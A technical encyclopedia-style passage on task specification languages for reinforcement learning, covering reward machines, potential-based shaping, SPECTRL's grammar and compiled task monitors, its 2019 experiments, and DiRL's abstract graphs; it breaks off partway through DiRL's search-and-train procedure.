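# Programmatic and domain-specific specification languages for reinforcement learning tasks

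## Tasks, rewards and the places where a program can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train controllers for robotic arms, cars and hot-air balloons. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that a person has to program the rewards, even when the agent works in the physical world. Usually that person writes a numerical formula and tunes it by hand until the agent behaves acceptably.

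A task specification is an alternative to a hand-tuned reward formula. It is text in a defined language that determines which of the agent's runs count as doing the task, or how well each run does it. The language is often domain-specific, meaning that it is small and made for one kind of problem, though some researchers use ordinary programs. Software then turns the text into something an agent can learn from. Related languages describe how the agent may carry out the task, or the situations in which it trains.

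### The key-and-door task

In one example task, an agent moves on a grid divided into two rooms by a locked door. The agent starts in the same room as the key. It has to fetch the key, open the door and reach a goal square in the other room, while avoiding a hazard square that ends the run. Without the hazard, this is *Door Key*, a standard test environment from the Farama Foundation. Its agent picks one of seven actions at each step: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle the door, and two that have no effect.

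The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. In the grid, a state records the agent's square and direction, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing the next action, usually implemented as a neural network. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

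A reward function attaches a number $r_t$ to each step $t$. The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive late. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps counts for about 0.37. The learner does not know the transition probabilities and has to discover their effects by acting.

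Discounting keeps infinite sums finite, but it also builds in a preference for speed that the user may not have intended. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on learning from logical specifications, gives an example that carries over easily to the grid. A risky route reaches the goal in one move half the time and otherwise ends in the hazard. On a safe route, the agent moves to a gate and waits there, and at each step the gate lets it through to the goal with a small probability ε. The safe route succeeds with probability 1, the risky one with probability 0.5. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, the expected discounted return is $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$ for the risky route and $\varepsilon\gamma^2/[(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)]$ for the safe one. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these values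 are 4.5 and about 0.74, so the agent learns to take the risky route.

Raising γ does not solve the problem, because the reversal returns when ε is smaller. The tutorial reports a general theorem: for some tasks without a time limit, no discounted reward function chosen without knowing the transition probabilities can guarantee that the policy with the highest expected return is also the one most likely to succeed. A fixed limit of H steps removes this difficulty, because the user can give a reward of 1 at the end if the trajectory did the task and 0 otherwise. However, that reward depends on the whole trajectory, while standard learning algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

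### Order and memory

"First the key, then the goal" is a condition on trajectories, and it is hard to express as a reward on states. In a simplified version of the example, a corridor has the key at the left end, the goal at the right end and the agent in the middle. No door blocks the way, and the state records only the agent's square. A reward for standing on the goal square is the same whether or not the agent went left first, and going right at once is quicker. The policy has the same problem, because on the middle square the agent should turn left before it has the key and right afterwards, and no fixed rule that takes only the square as input can do both.

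Jothimurugan and colleagues make the same point with the task of going to a place and coming back, where the right reward on the path depends on whether the agent is going or returning. The limitation also affects tasks that don't involve ordering. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) formalises three kinds of task and proves that each includes cases that no reward function on the current state can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward function exists and construct one if it does.

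The usual remedy is to add progress to the state. For the corridor, one extra bit, "has the key", is enough, since a reward for being at the goal with the bit set expresses the order exactly. In *Door Key*, the lock makes this bit unnecessary because the agent cannot get through without the key. In many other tasks, such as inspecting room A and then room B, nothing in the environment records progress, so the user has to add the record by hand. In the dissertation *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with the later tutorial, Jothimurugan (2023) lists this among the reasons hand-written rewards are hard to get right, along with the need to balance several objectives in a single number.

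### Late rewards and exploitable ones

A correctly specified task can still be hard to learn. A successful run in *Door Key* earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and a failed run earns 0. The agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. Until random movement happens to complete the whole sequence within the time limit, every run earns 0, whether the agent opened the door or spent the run facing a wall. The Farama Foundation says this sparse reward makes the environment hard for classical algorithms.

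Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards so that the agent gets feedback before it finishes the task. Careless shaping changes the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. With one bonus that looked reasonable, the agent rode in a loop and collected the bonus repeatedly. A Brown University lecture (2024) gives a football example in which a player that gets a bonus for reaching the ball touches it continually and never tries to score.

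An agent that can drop the key can exploit a pick-up reward in the same way. If each pick-up earns 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that picks up and drops the key forever collects 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5, while reaching the goal earns 1 once. Giving the bonus only for the first pick-up stops the loop. However, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, a one-time milestone bonus can still change which trajectories earn the highest return. For example, if the door is already open, the agent may go back for a key it does not need.

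Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping without this defect in 1999. The user chooses a potential function Φ, a rough estimate of how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ the quantity

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let Φ be 0.5 when the agent holds the key and 0 when it does not. Picking the key up earns 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Dropping it costs 0.5, which one step of discounting reduces to 0.495, so the loop earns exactly nothing. The same cancellation happens along any trajectory of T steps, since each intermediate potential enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus:

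$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy cannot affect this term, so the set of optimal policies does not change. Single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping.

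*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that when runs have finite length, every terminal state must have potential zero. This condition is easy to overlook. If the user leaves Φ at 0.5 for an agent that steps on the hazard while holding the key, the agent keeps part of the shaping bonus even though it dies.

The theorem also covers only which policies are optimal, not how quickly a learner finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows how this might happen with a calculation for a grid with lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that the start has potential −1. Halfway to the goal, the best ordinary step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12. A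 step into the lava ends the run and raises the potential from −0.5 to 0, so it earns 0.5 immediately. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of shaping rewards is the same for dying as for succeeding, and only the task reward separates them, but the immediate shaping reward favors stepping into the lava.

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that writing a reward by hand mixes up specifying the task (what the agent should accomplish) with shaping the reward (which numbers will guide the agent there). Most of the languages in this field rely on this distinction. Someone who raises the key bonus because training has stalled is shaping the reward, and may change the task without noticing. With a separate specification, the user can change the numbers as often as training requires and still check the result against a fixed definition of success.

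### What makes it a language

A specification language has a grammar, which determines which texts are well formed, and a semantics, which assigns each well-formed text a meaning. Linear temporal logic, a much-used notation for statements about sequences of events, serves as an example. Its building blocks are predicates, yes-or-no tests on a state such as "the agent is at the key". The grammar allows the user to join formulas with "and" and "not" and to put "Eventually" or "Always" in front of them. In this notation the key-and-door task is

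*Eventually (key and Eventually goal) and Always not hazard.*

The semantics maps every trajectory to true or false. "Eventually p" holds from a given moment if p is true then or at some later moment, and "Always p" holds if p is true from that moment on. These exact definitions reveal decisions that an English sentence hides. For example, the formula accepts a trajectory that touches the goal, goes back for the key and then returns to the goal. To rule that out, a user has to add a clause or end the run when the agent first reaches the goal.

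An interpreter or a compiler then connects the text to training. An interpreter executes the text directly while the agent runs, whereas a compiler first translates it into another form. For task languages, that form is very often a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one by one and moves between its states according to a fixed table. Its current state is its only memory. The key-and-door task needs four states if the run ends at the goal.

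| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | key | has key | 0 |
| no key | hazard | failed | 0 |
| has key | goal | done | 1 |
| has key | hazard | failed | 0 |

Any other event leaves the automaton where it is. An automaton that outputs rewards in this way is a reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced. The agent observes both the environment state and the automaton state, and the reward depends only on the latest step between such pairs, so ordinary algorithms apply again. Jothimurugan describes this as the common approach in the field, in which researchers translate the specification into an automaton, combine it with the MDP, attach rewards to the combined transitions, and run a standard learning algorithm.

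The table is also useful to a learner that can read it. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that the agent is usually given the reward function as a black box, although its code exists and contains useful structure. In the corridor, an agent that reaches the goal without the key earns nothing. The table shows that the same step would have earned 1 in the state "has key", so the learning algorithm can store that hypothetical experience alongside the real one. When the agent later finds the key, it has already learned something about the way to the goal.

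A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot base rewards on an unbounded count, such as the number of visits to a square. A general-purpose program can, but no algorithm can answer every question about what such programs do. In all these languages, somebody also has to supply the test behind each predicate. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that the system can evaluate every predicate in every state, which they call a common assumption in the literature. In a grid, the test is one comparison, but a robot with a camera may need a trained classifier to detect "holding the key", and the specification is then only as reliable as the classifier.

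### Objective, behaviour and environment

A program can define three parts of a learning problem: the objective (which trajectories are good), the behaviour (what the agent may do and which decisions are left to learning), and the environment (the situations in which the agent trains). The main families of language are grouped below by the part they define.

| Family | What a user might write for the key-and-door task | Part defined |
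|---|---|---|
| Languages of goals and constraints, such as SPECTRL | reach the key, then the goal, and never touch the hazard | objective |
| Reward programs | code that pays for the key, the door and the goal, perhaps with the amounts left blank | objective |
| Probabilistic programs | a random process that generates runs, conditioned on success | objective |
| Partial programs | "go to the key, go to the door, open it, go to the goal", with each route left to the learner | behaviour |
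| Policy sketches | a list of subtask names: get key, open door, reach goal | behaviour |
| Behaviour trees | a tree of checks and actions that tests for the key and then runs a learned part | behaviour |
| Planning languages | "opening the door requires the key and makes the door open", plus a start and a goal | environment |
| Scenario languages | the squares where key, door and hazard may appear, and how often | environment |

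These categories overlap in places. A planning language includes a goal, so it also contributes to the objective, and a probabilistic program can generate training situations as well as define success.

A program that constrains behaviour does not define the task, though it often reads as if it does. The partial program in the table fixes the order of the four steps and leaves the routes open. It does not rank a route around the hazard above a route across it, so an agent can follow every line and still die on the way to the door. The user must still supply a reward or a specification that ranks the routes. The constraint can also work against the objective. When the door is already open, the program still requires the agent to fetch the key, and learning within the open choices cannot remove this detour.

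Environment programs affect the result by determining the starting states over which $J(\pi)$ is averaged. If the key lies in the same corner in every training run, a policy that always walks to that corner scores as well as one that looks for the key, so the reward does not favor learning to search.

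## SPECTRL: a language of reaching, avoiding, sequence and choice

The key-and-door task requires the agent to reach certain places in order and stay off the hazard. SPECTRL, short for "Specifying Tasks for Reinforcement Learning", is a small language for expressing such requirements, as well as choices between alternatives. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019) introduced it in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, along with a compiler that turns a specification into a shaped reward. They assume that users often have a sequence of high-level steps in mind. A quadcopter, for example, might have to fly to a place, take a photograph and return to its owner without hitting a building or draining its battery.

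### What the user writes

A specification φ takes one of four forms:

$$\varphi ::= \text{achieve } b \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \text{ ensuring } b \;\mid\; \varphi_1;\,\varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \text{ or } \varphi_2$$

The letter b stands for a predicate. The user supplies the basic predicates, which can in principle be any functions of the state, and joins them with "and" and "or". In the navigation examples, "reach x" is true when each coordinate of the robot's position is within 1 of the matching coordinate of x, and "avoid O" is true outside the region O. The grammar has no "not", so the user defines "avoid O" directly instead of negating "inside O".

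Take a trajectory ζ of length t, with states $s_0, \dots, s_t$. The yes-or-no meaning of each form is:

| Form | ζ satisfies it when |
|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true in some state $s_i$ with i < t |
| φ ensuring b | ζ satisfies φ, and b is true in every state $s_i$ with i < t |
| φ₁; φ₂ | some i < t splits ζ into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second part that satisfies φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | ζ satisfies φ₁, or φ₂, or both |

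The key-and-door task becomes *(achieve key; achieve goal) ensuring avoid hazard*. The brackets make the constraint apply to both parts of the task. In *achieve key; (achieve goal ensuring avoid hazard)*, it applies only to the second part, so the agent may cross the hazard on its way to the key if it can survive doing so. An outer "ensuring" also continues to apply after the agent has finished the task. In a 40-step run, an agent that reaches the goal at step 20 still fails if it drifts onto the hazard at step 30.

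No state counts toward both parts of a sequence, so *achieve b; achieve b* requires b at two different steps. An agent can satisfy it by standing still for two steps. A user who wants the agent to leave and come back has to name a place in between.

These rules exclude the last state $s_t$. Jothimurugan's 2023 dissertation restates them to include it. The grammar has not changed, and *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, a 2026 paper on long tasks, uses the same four constructs.

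### Scores instead of yes and no

A reward of 1 or 0 at the end is usually too sparse to train on, so the compiler starts from a second, numerical meaning. For each basic predicate, the user provides a score that is positive exactly when the predicate is true and larger when it holds by a wider margin. Jothimurugan and colleagues use 1 − d(s, x) for "reach x", where d is the largest difference in any coordinate, and d(s, O) for "avoid O". The score of "b₁ and b₂" is the smaller of their two scores, and that of "b₁ or b₂" is the larger.

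The same idea extends to whole trajectories. Write $[\varphi](\zeta)$ for the score of φ on ζ, and $\zeta_{i:j}$ for the piece of ζ from $s_i$ to $s_j$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
[\text{achieve } b](\zeta) &= \max_{i<t}\,[b](s_i)\\
[\varphi \text{ ensuring } b](\zeta) &= \min\{[\varphi](\zeta),\,[b](s_0),\dots,[b](s_{t-1})\}\\
[\varphi_1;\varphi_2](\zeta) &= \max_{i<t}\,\min\{[\varphi_1](\zeta_{0:i}),\,[\varphi_2](\zeta_{i:t})\}\\
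[\varphi_1 \text{ or } \varphi_2](\zeta) &= \max\{[\varphi_1](\zeta),\,[\varphi_2](\zeta)\}
\end{aligned}$$

"Achieve" scores a trajectory by its best moment, and "ensuring" scores it by its worst. A sequence scores each way of splitting the trajectory in two by the lower-scoring half, then takes the highest of those scores. A trajectory satisfies a specification φ exactly when its score for φ is positive.

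An example is the task *(achieve reach q; achieve reach p) ensuring avoid O* over five counted steps. The scores are illustrative and do not come from a single real map.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach q | −3 | 0.4 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| reach p | −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0.7 |
| distance to O | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |

If the split comes after step 1, the first part contains only the score −3 for q, so that split scores −3. A split after step 2, 3 or 4 puts the 0.4 in the first part and the 0.7 in the second, so it scores the smaller of these, 0.4. The sequence takes the score of its best split, which is 0.4. The smallest distance to the obstacle is 0.3, at step 3, so the whole trajectory scores min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.3.

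The agent's closest approach to the obstacle determines the result. Landing closer to the centre of p would not raise it. Staying farther from the obstacle would, but only up to 0.4, where the visit to q becomes the limit. The minimum also compares quantities in different units, such as metres from a wall and litres of fuel, so the user's choice of scale affects which shortfall the learner tries to reduce.

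*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that SPECTRL uses quantitative information only to shape the reward, while the Runtime Monitoring Language also uses it to define the task. In SPECTRL, changing the scores changes the training signal, but the same trajectories count as successes as long as the scores keep the correct signs.

### Compiling into a task monitor

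The trajectory score has a drawback as a reward because it picks the best split only once the whole run is known, while the agent has to choose during the run whether to head for q or for p. The compiler therefore builds a task monitor, an automaton with numerical registers that records which subtasks are complete and how well the run has met each requirement so far. Reward machines do a similar job, but Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that SPECTRL users write a formula and never have to draw the automaton, and that the monitor's registers can store real numbers.

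The construction follows the grammar:

- For *achieve b*, the compiler creates two monitor states, "not yet" and "done", and a register that stores the score of b at the moment of the move between them.
- For *φ ensuring b*, it takes the monitor for φ and adds a register for the lowest score of b so far.
- For *φ₁; φ₂*, it links the final states of the first monitor to the successors of the second monitor's start, so that the handover costs no extra step. The link opens only if the first part has a positive score.
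- For *φ₁ or φ₂*, it merges the two start states, and the first move out of the merged state selects a branch.

Apart from loops that keep the monitor where it is, the resulting graph has no cycles.

In the worked example, the monitor has four states and three registers. Register $x_1$ stores the score for q, $x_2$ the score for p, and $x_3$ the smallest distance to the obstacle.

| After step | Monitor state | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
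|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | heading for q | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| 1 | heading for q | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | q reached | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | heading for p | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | heading for p | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | done | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The monitor moves on from the state "q reached" only if the registers for q and the obstacle are both positive. The reward at the end is the smallest register value, 0.3, which matches the score computed by hand.

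The learner now works in an extended MDP whose states are triples (s, m, v) of the environment state, the monitor state and the register values. The robot may pass through the region around q for several steps, and any of them could count as the visit, so the policy chooses a monitor transition together with each ordinary action. A transition is available only when its condition holds. Timing affects the reward because the score stored in $x_1$ when the agent declares q reached stays there and caps the reward for the whole run. If the agent declares q reached at the edge of the region, it might store 0.1, but if it waits one more step, it might store 0.9.

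Jothimurugan and colleagues train a separate small neural network for each monitor state. Each network takes the environment state and the registers as input and outputs both an ordinary action and a preference over the available monitor transitions. After training, the monitor runs alongside the policy as its memory.

### Two layers of partial credit

The scores are the first layer of shaping, because a run that passes farther from the obstacle gets a higher reward. But a run that never reaches a final monitor state has a basic reward $\tilde R$ of −∞ whatever its scores, so the second layer replaces −∞ with a finite number that reflects how far the run got.

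For a non-final monitor state m, let α(s, m, v) be the score of the most nearly satisfied condition for leaving m. While the agent is heading for q, α is the score of "reach q". Let $d_m$ be the length of the longest path from the monitor's start to m, and D the largest such length. The user also supplies two constants: $C_u$, which is at least as large as |α| can ever be, and $C_\ell$, which lies below every reward that a run can earn in a final state. If a run of T steps ends in m, having entered it at step i, its shaped reward is

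$$\tilde R_s = \max_{i\le j<T}\alpha(s_j,m,v_j) + 2C_u\,(d_m - D) + C_\ell .$$

A run that ends in a final state keeps its basic reward.

In the worked example D = 3. Suppose α always stays between −10 and 10, so $C_u$ = 10 is valid, and let $C_\ell$ = −1. A run that never reaches q and comes no closer than 1.5 to it earns −0.5 − 60 − 1 = −61.5. A run that reaches q, moves on and comes no closer than 4 to p earns −3 − 20 − 1 = −24. Completed runs earn between 0 and 1. Each monitor state has its own band of rewards, and the bands can touch but not overlap, so a run that hovers near q cannot earn more than one that reaches it. The looping bicycle could collect the same credit repeatedly, but a run here cannot, because it receives one reward at the end.

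The partial credit is only as good as the distance measure. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews, one reviewer asked what happens when a physical barrier stands between the agent and its target. In the key-and-door grid, the square by the wall nearest to the goal may score better than every square on the way to the door. An agent credited for its closest approach can then get stuck at the wall. The language allows a better measure, such as walking distance, but the user has to know the layout to write one.

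### What the two theorems guarantee

By Theorem 3.1 of the 2019 paper, a trajectory satisfies φ if and only if some sequence of monitor choices along it gives a positive basic reward, $\tilde R > 0$. An agent can therefore complete the task and still receive no positive reward if it chooses its monitor transitions badly. In the dissertation's version of the theorem, the run with monitor choices is one step longer than the trajectory, because the monitor takes an extra step to read the last state.

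Theorem 3.2 shows that, under the second layer of shaping, a run with a higher basic reward than another also has a higher shaped reward. If two runs end in different non-final monitor states, the run that ends in the state with the larger $d_m$ gets a shaped reward at least as high as the other's.

Both theorems compare individual runs. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a deterministic policy produces only one run, so ranking runs is the same as ranking policies, and the shaping preserves the optimal policy. Jothimurugan and colleagues claim this guarantee only for deterministic MDPs, but they report that the shaping works well in practice for stochastic ones.

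When transitions are random, a policy's runs vary, and the learner maximises their average score. Even the first layer can then favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy always completes the worked task with a score of 0.3. Another scores 0.9 in 60% of its runs, but in the other 40% it completes both visits, touches the obstacle and scores 0. The learner prefers the second policy because its average is 0.54.

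The second layer can cause a larger reversal. The monitor does not block a run that hits the obstacle on the way from q to p. Such a run can still enter the final state, with a reward of 0. Compare two policies using the constants above:

| Policy | Outcome | Probability of satisfying φ | Average shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 90% of runs succeed with score 0.5; 10% run out of time 4 units from p | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 24 = −1.95 |
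| reckless | every run visits q, then cuts through the obstacle to p | 0 | 0 |

The learner prefers the policy that never satisfies the specification. This is consistent with Theorem 3.2, because each successful run of the careful policy still scores higher than every reckless run. The problem arises because the theorem sets no upper limit on the gaps between bands. The risk is greatest when even good policies sometimes run out of time. If the agent can succeed almost every time, the large penalties rarely enter the average.

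### The 2019 experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated robot that moves in a plane. The state contains the robot's position and remaining fuel. Each action is a velocity of at most 1 along each axis, and random noise disturbs every move. Fuel use is proportional to speed and to the distance from the vertical axis. The robot starts at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel and has 40 steps. The obstacle O is a square with opposite corners at (4, 4) and (6, 6), directly between the start and the first target of most tasks.

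| Task | Targets | Constraint | Runs of SPECTRL that came near 100% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | (5, 10) | avoid O | 5 of 5 |
| φ₂ | (5, 10) | avoid O, keep fuel above 0 | 5 of 5 |
| φ₃ | (5, 10), then (5, 0) | avoid O | 5 of 5 |
| φ₄ | (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10) | avoid O | 5 of 5 |
| φ₅ | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0) in order | avoid O | 5 of 5 |
| φ₆ | as φ₅, then (10, 10) | avoid O | 4 of 5 |
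| φ₇ | as φ₆, then (0, 0) | avoid O | 4 of 5 |

In the longest task, touching all five target regions takes about 36 of the 40 available steps even at full speed, by a rough estimate from the geometry.

The learning algorithm was augmented random search, which perturbs a policy's parameters at random and moves them in the directions that earned more reward. One baseline, TLTL (truncated linear temporal logic), used the same algorithm with the score of a temporal formula directly as the reward. The other, the constrained cross-entropy method (CCE), learns from an objective and separate safety constraints. Each baseline used a single network that received only the environment state.

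TLTL performed about as well as SPECTRL on φ₁, φ₃ and φ₄, at least in some runs, although SPECTRL converged faster on φ₁ and φ₄. CCE got worse when φ₂ added the fuel constraint. Both baselines did poorly on φ₅, φ₆ and φ₇, which require memory. At (5, 0), as in the middle of the corridor, the right direction depends on what the robot has already visited. In φ₃, the robot also returns to (5, 0), but the task ends there, so it can go up one side of the obstacle and down the other without needing two different actions in the same place.

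These results show that the monitor's memory helps, but they are a weaker test of the reward itself. One NeurIPS reviewer suspected that adding some history to the state would be a small change to TLTL, and the experiments do not include that version. They do include a version of SPECTRL that keeps the memory but drops the second layer of shaping. That version could learn only if random search found a policy that reached a final monitor state, and its performance dropped most on the long sequences. Partial credit therefore matters even when the agent has memory. It is still unclear whether SPECTRL's formula beats simpler bonuses for each target.

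In the introduction, Jothimurugan and colleagues claim a success rate of at least 97% on every task. In the results section, they report that success on φ₆ and φ₇ came near 100% in four of five runs, so one run fell short. The two statements are consistent only if the 97% describes typical runs and not all of them. The learning curves don't resolve this, because they leave out the best and worst of the five runs and average the other three. For φ₆ and φ₇, this excludes the run that fell short. If that run had ended at zero, the average over all five would be about 80%.

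A second experiment used cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart must keep a hinged pole upright. Here the cart also had to move right to position 0.5 and return to 0, keeping the pole within π/15 (12 degrees) of vertical throughout. Over three runs, SPECTRL learned the task, TLTL learned it more slowly, and CCE failed. NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper, but the meta-review singled out the cart-pole results as an issue to fix before publication. One reviewer had asked for the baselines that the final text includes. Another doubted that such simple tasks demonstrated any new capability, and noted that earlier work on TLTL had used a real robotic arm.

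### Why the tasks are finite

SPECTRL describes tasks that an agent can finish. In the dissertation, Jothimurugan explains this as a deliberate departure from linear temporal logic, which was designed for behaviour that never ends. Many robot tasks have a deadline, and a fixed horizon of H steps avoids the mismatch between discounted rewards and success probability. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end, the policies that maximize expected reward also maximize the probability of success.

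The other difficulty is the amount of experience a learner needs. A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if it finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. The 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues explains why no such algorithm exists even for "eventually reach g" when time is unlimited. Suppose an agent can keep trying door A or commit for good to door B. In one world, A never opens and B opens with a tiny probability x at each step. In another, the roles are swapped. Given unlimited time, an agent that chooses the right door succeeds with probability 1, and one that chooses the wrong door never succeeds. But if x is small enough, the learner will almost certainly see the same samples in both worlds, so it cannot tell which door to choose.

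A deadline makes the problem harmless. With x = 0.000001 and 40 steps, even the right door opens with a probability of only about 0.00004, so choosing the wrong door barely lowers the chance of success. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved more generally in 2021 that a PAC algorithm exists for a formula of linear temporal logic exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a run satisfies it.

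These guarantees apply to the reward of 1 or 0. SPECTRL's shaped reward is easier to learn from, but it is no longer exact in stochastic environments, as the careful and reckless policies show.

The restriction excludes some natural requests, such as the tutorial's example "repeatedly monitor an area", a patrol with no end. The grammar also has no loop, so a user who wants three laps between rooms A and B must write out all six visits. Every visit adds monitor states with their own networks. Visiting several rooms in any order requires a separate alternative for each order.

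SPECTRL also has no "if". A user can often rewrite a condition as a choice between guarded cases. "Go to the goal, but if the alarm sounds, go to the exit" becomes *(achieve goal ensuring quiet) or (achieve alarm; achieve exit)*. The right runs satisfy this specification, but the monitor makes it awkward to learn. If the agent declares the goal reached at step 10 and the alarm sounds at step 15, the agent has committed to the first branch and cannot switch. A good policy has to wait at the goal and declare success only at the end of the run.

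In principle, such rewriting is possible for any finitary specification. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, a 2023 paper on verified controllers, proves that SPECTRL can express all of them. The proof represents each acceptable run as a chain of H predicates, one per time step. A task that accepts many different runs needs a separate chain for each one in this construction. Two basic predicates give four possible observations per step, so a task with a horizon of 40 could need up to 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, chains.

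The restriction keeps the structure of formulas simple enough for other software to use. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, a 2025 paper on repairing specifications, relies on the fact that every SPECTRL formula has an equivalent abstract graph, which has no cycles and whose edges are subtasks.

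## Learning one policy per subtask from the structure of a specification

SPECTRL's task monitor gives an agent memory and partial credit, but the whole policy still learns from one reward at the end of each run. If a robot misses the fifth of five targets, training updates every network it used from that one reward. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiRL, an algorithm that instead splits the specification into subtasks, trains a separate policy for each, and searches for the sequence of subtasks most likely to succeed.

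Their main example is a building with nine rooms in a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left room. It has to visit S₁ (top left) or S₂ (bottom right), then S₃ (top right), and avoid an obstacle O on the way to S₁. With "S₁" as shorthand for "reach S₁", the specification is

*((achieve S₁ or achieve S₂); achieve S₃) ensuring avoid O.*

The route to S₂ is clear, but walls block the direct way from S₂ to S₃. In a NeurIPS talk with the same title as the paper, Bansal, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) call this problem myopia. A learner asked only to reach "S₁ or S₂" chooses S₂ because it is easier to reach, but that choice doesn't help when the task continues to S₃. The talk also includes a hand-written reward function for this task that stores progress in a global counter the learner cannot observe.

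### From text to graph

DiRL first turns the specification into a directed acyclic graph, called an abstract graph. Each vertex represents a region of the state space, such as all states in which the agent is at the key. Each edge has a set of safe trajectories, and its subtask is to follow one of them from one region to the next. A run completes the task if it follows a path from the initial vertex to a final vertex and stays safe on every edge.

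The construction has one rule for each operator of the language:

- For *achieve b*, the graph has two vertices and one edge. The initial vertex covers all states, the final vertex covers the states where b is true, and every trajectory is safe.
- For *φ ensuring b*, DiRL keeps the graph of φ. It removes the trajectories on which b fails at some step from each edge, and the states where b is false from each vertex except the initial one.
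- For *φ₁; φ₂*, it deletes the initial vertex of the second graph and draws an edge from every final vertex of the first graph to every vertex that the deleted one led to. Only the final vertices of the second graph remain final.
- For *φ₁ or φ₂*, it merges the two initial vertices and keeps the final vertices of both graphs.

The key-and-door task becomes a chain, start → key → goal, with "avoid hazard" on both edges. The nine-room task becomes a graph with the edges start → S₁, start → S₂, S₁ → S₃ and S₂ → S₃.

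The two parts of a sequence can have different constraints, as in *(achieve key ensuring quiet); (achieve goal ensuring avoid hazard)*. This specification doesn't fix the step at which the first part ends, so the edge from key to goal accepts a trajectory that stays quiet for a while after the key and avoids the hazard from then on.

Only "achieve" adds a vertex, so the graph has one more vertex than the specification has "achieve" clauses. Jothimurugan and colleagues state the looser bound of |φ| + 1 vertices, where |φ| counts all operators. The number of edges can grow faster, since a choice among ten places followed by another choice among ten needs 100 edges between them. Still, the graph is far smaller than a list of all the ways to do the task. For example, ten two-way choices in a row give 38 edges but 1,024 paths.

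In the 2021 paper, a trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when it satisfies the graph (Theorem 3.4). The paper considers runs of unlimited length and counts a run as successful once some initial part of it satisfies φ, so drifting onto the hazard after reaching the goal no longer counts as failure.

### Training an edge when the search needs it

Suppose that every edge e already had a trained policy with a known success probability P(e). The best path would be the one with the largest product of probabilities. DiRL gives each edge the cost

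$$c(e) = -\log P(e),$$

which turns the product into a sum. An edge that always succeeds costs 0, an edge that never succeeds costs infinity, and the path with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to succeed. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths when no edge has a negative length, can then find it. At each stage, it processes the vertex with the cheapest known path from the start.

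In practice the policies do not exist yet, and training them all in advance has two drawbacks. Some edges may never matter. More seriously, a policy for S₁ → S₃ has to start somewhere in S₁, and the right starting states depend on the policy that brings the agent there. A policy trained from the centre of the room may fail if the agent always stops just inside the door. DiRL therefore alternates between search and training:

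1. Select the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from the start.
2. If it is a final vertex, return the policies along that path.
3. Otherwise, find the distribution of states in which those policies, run in order, enter the vertex's region.
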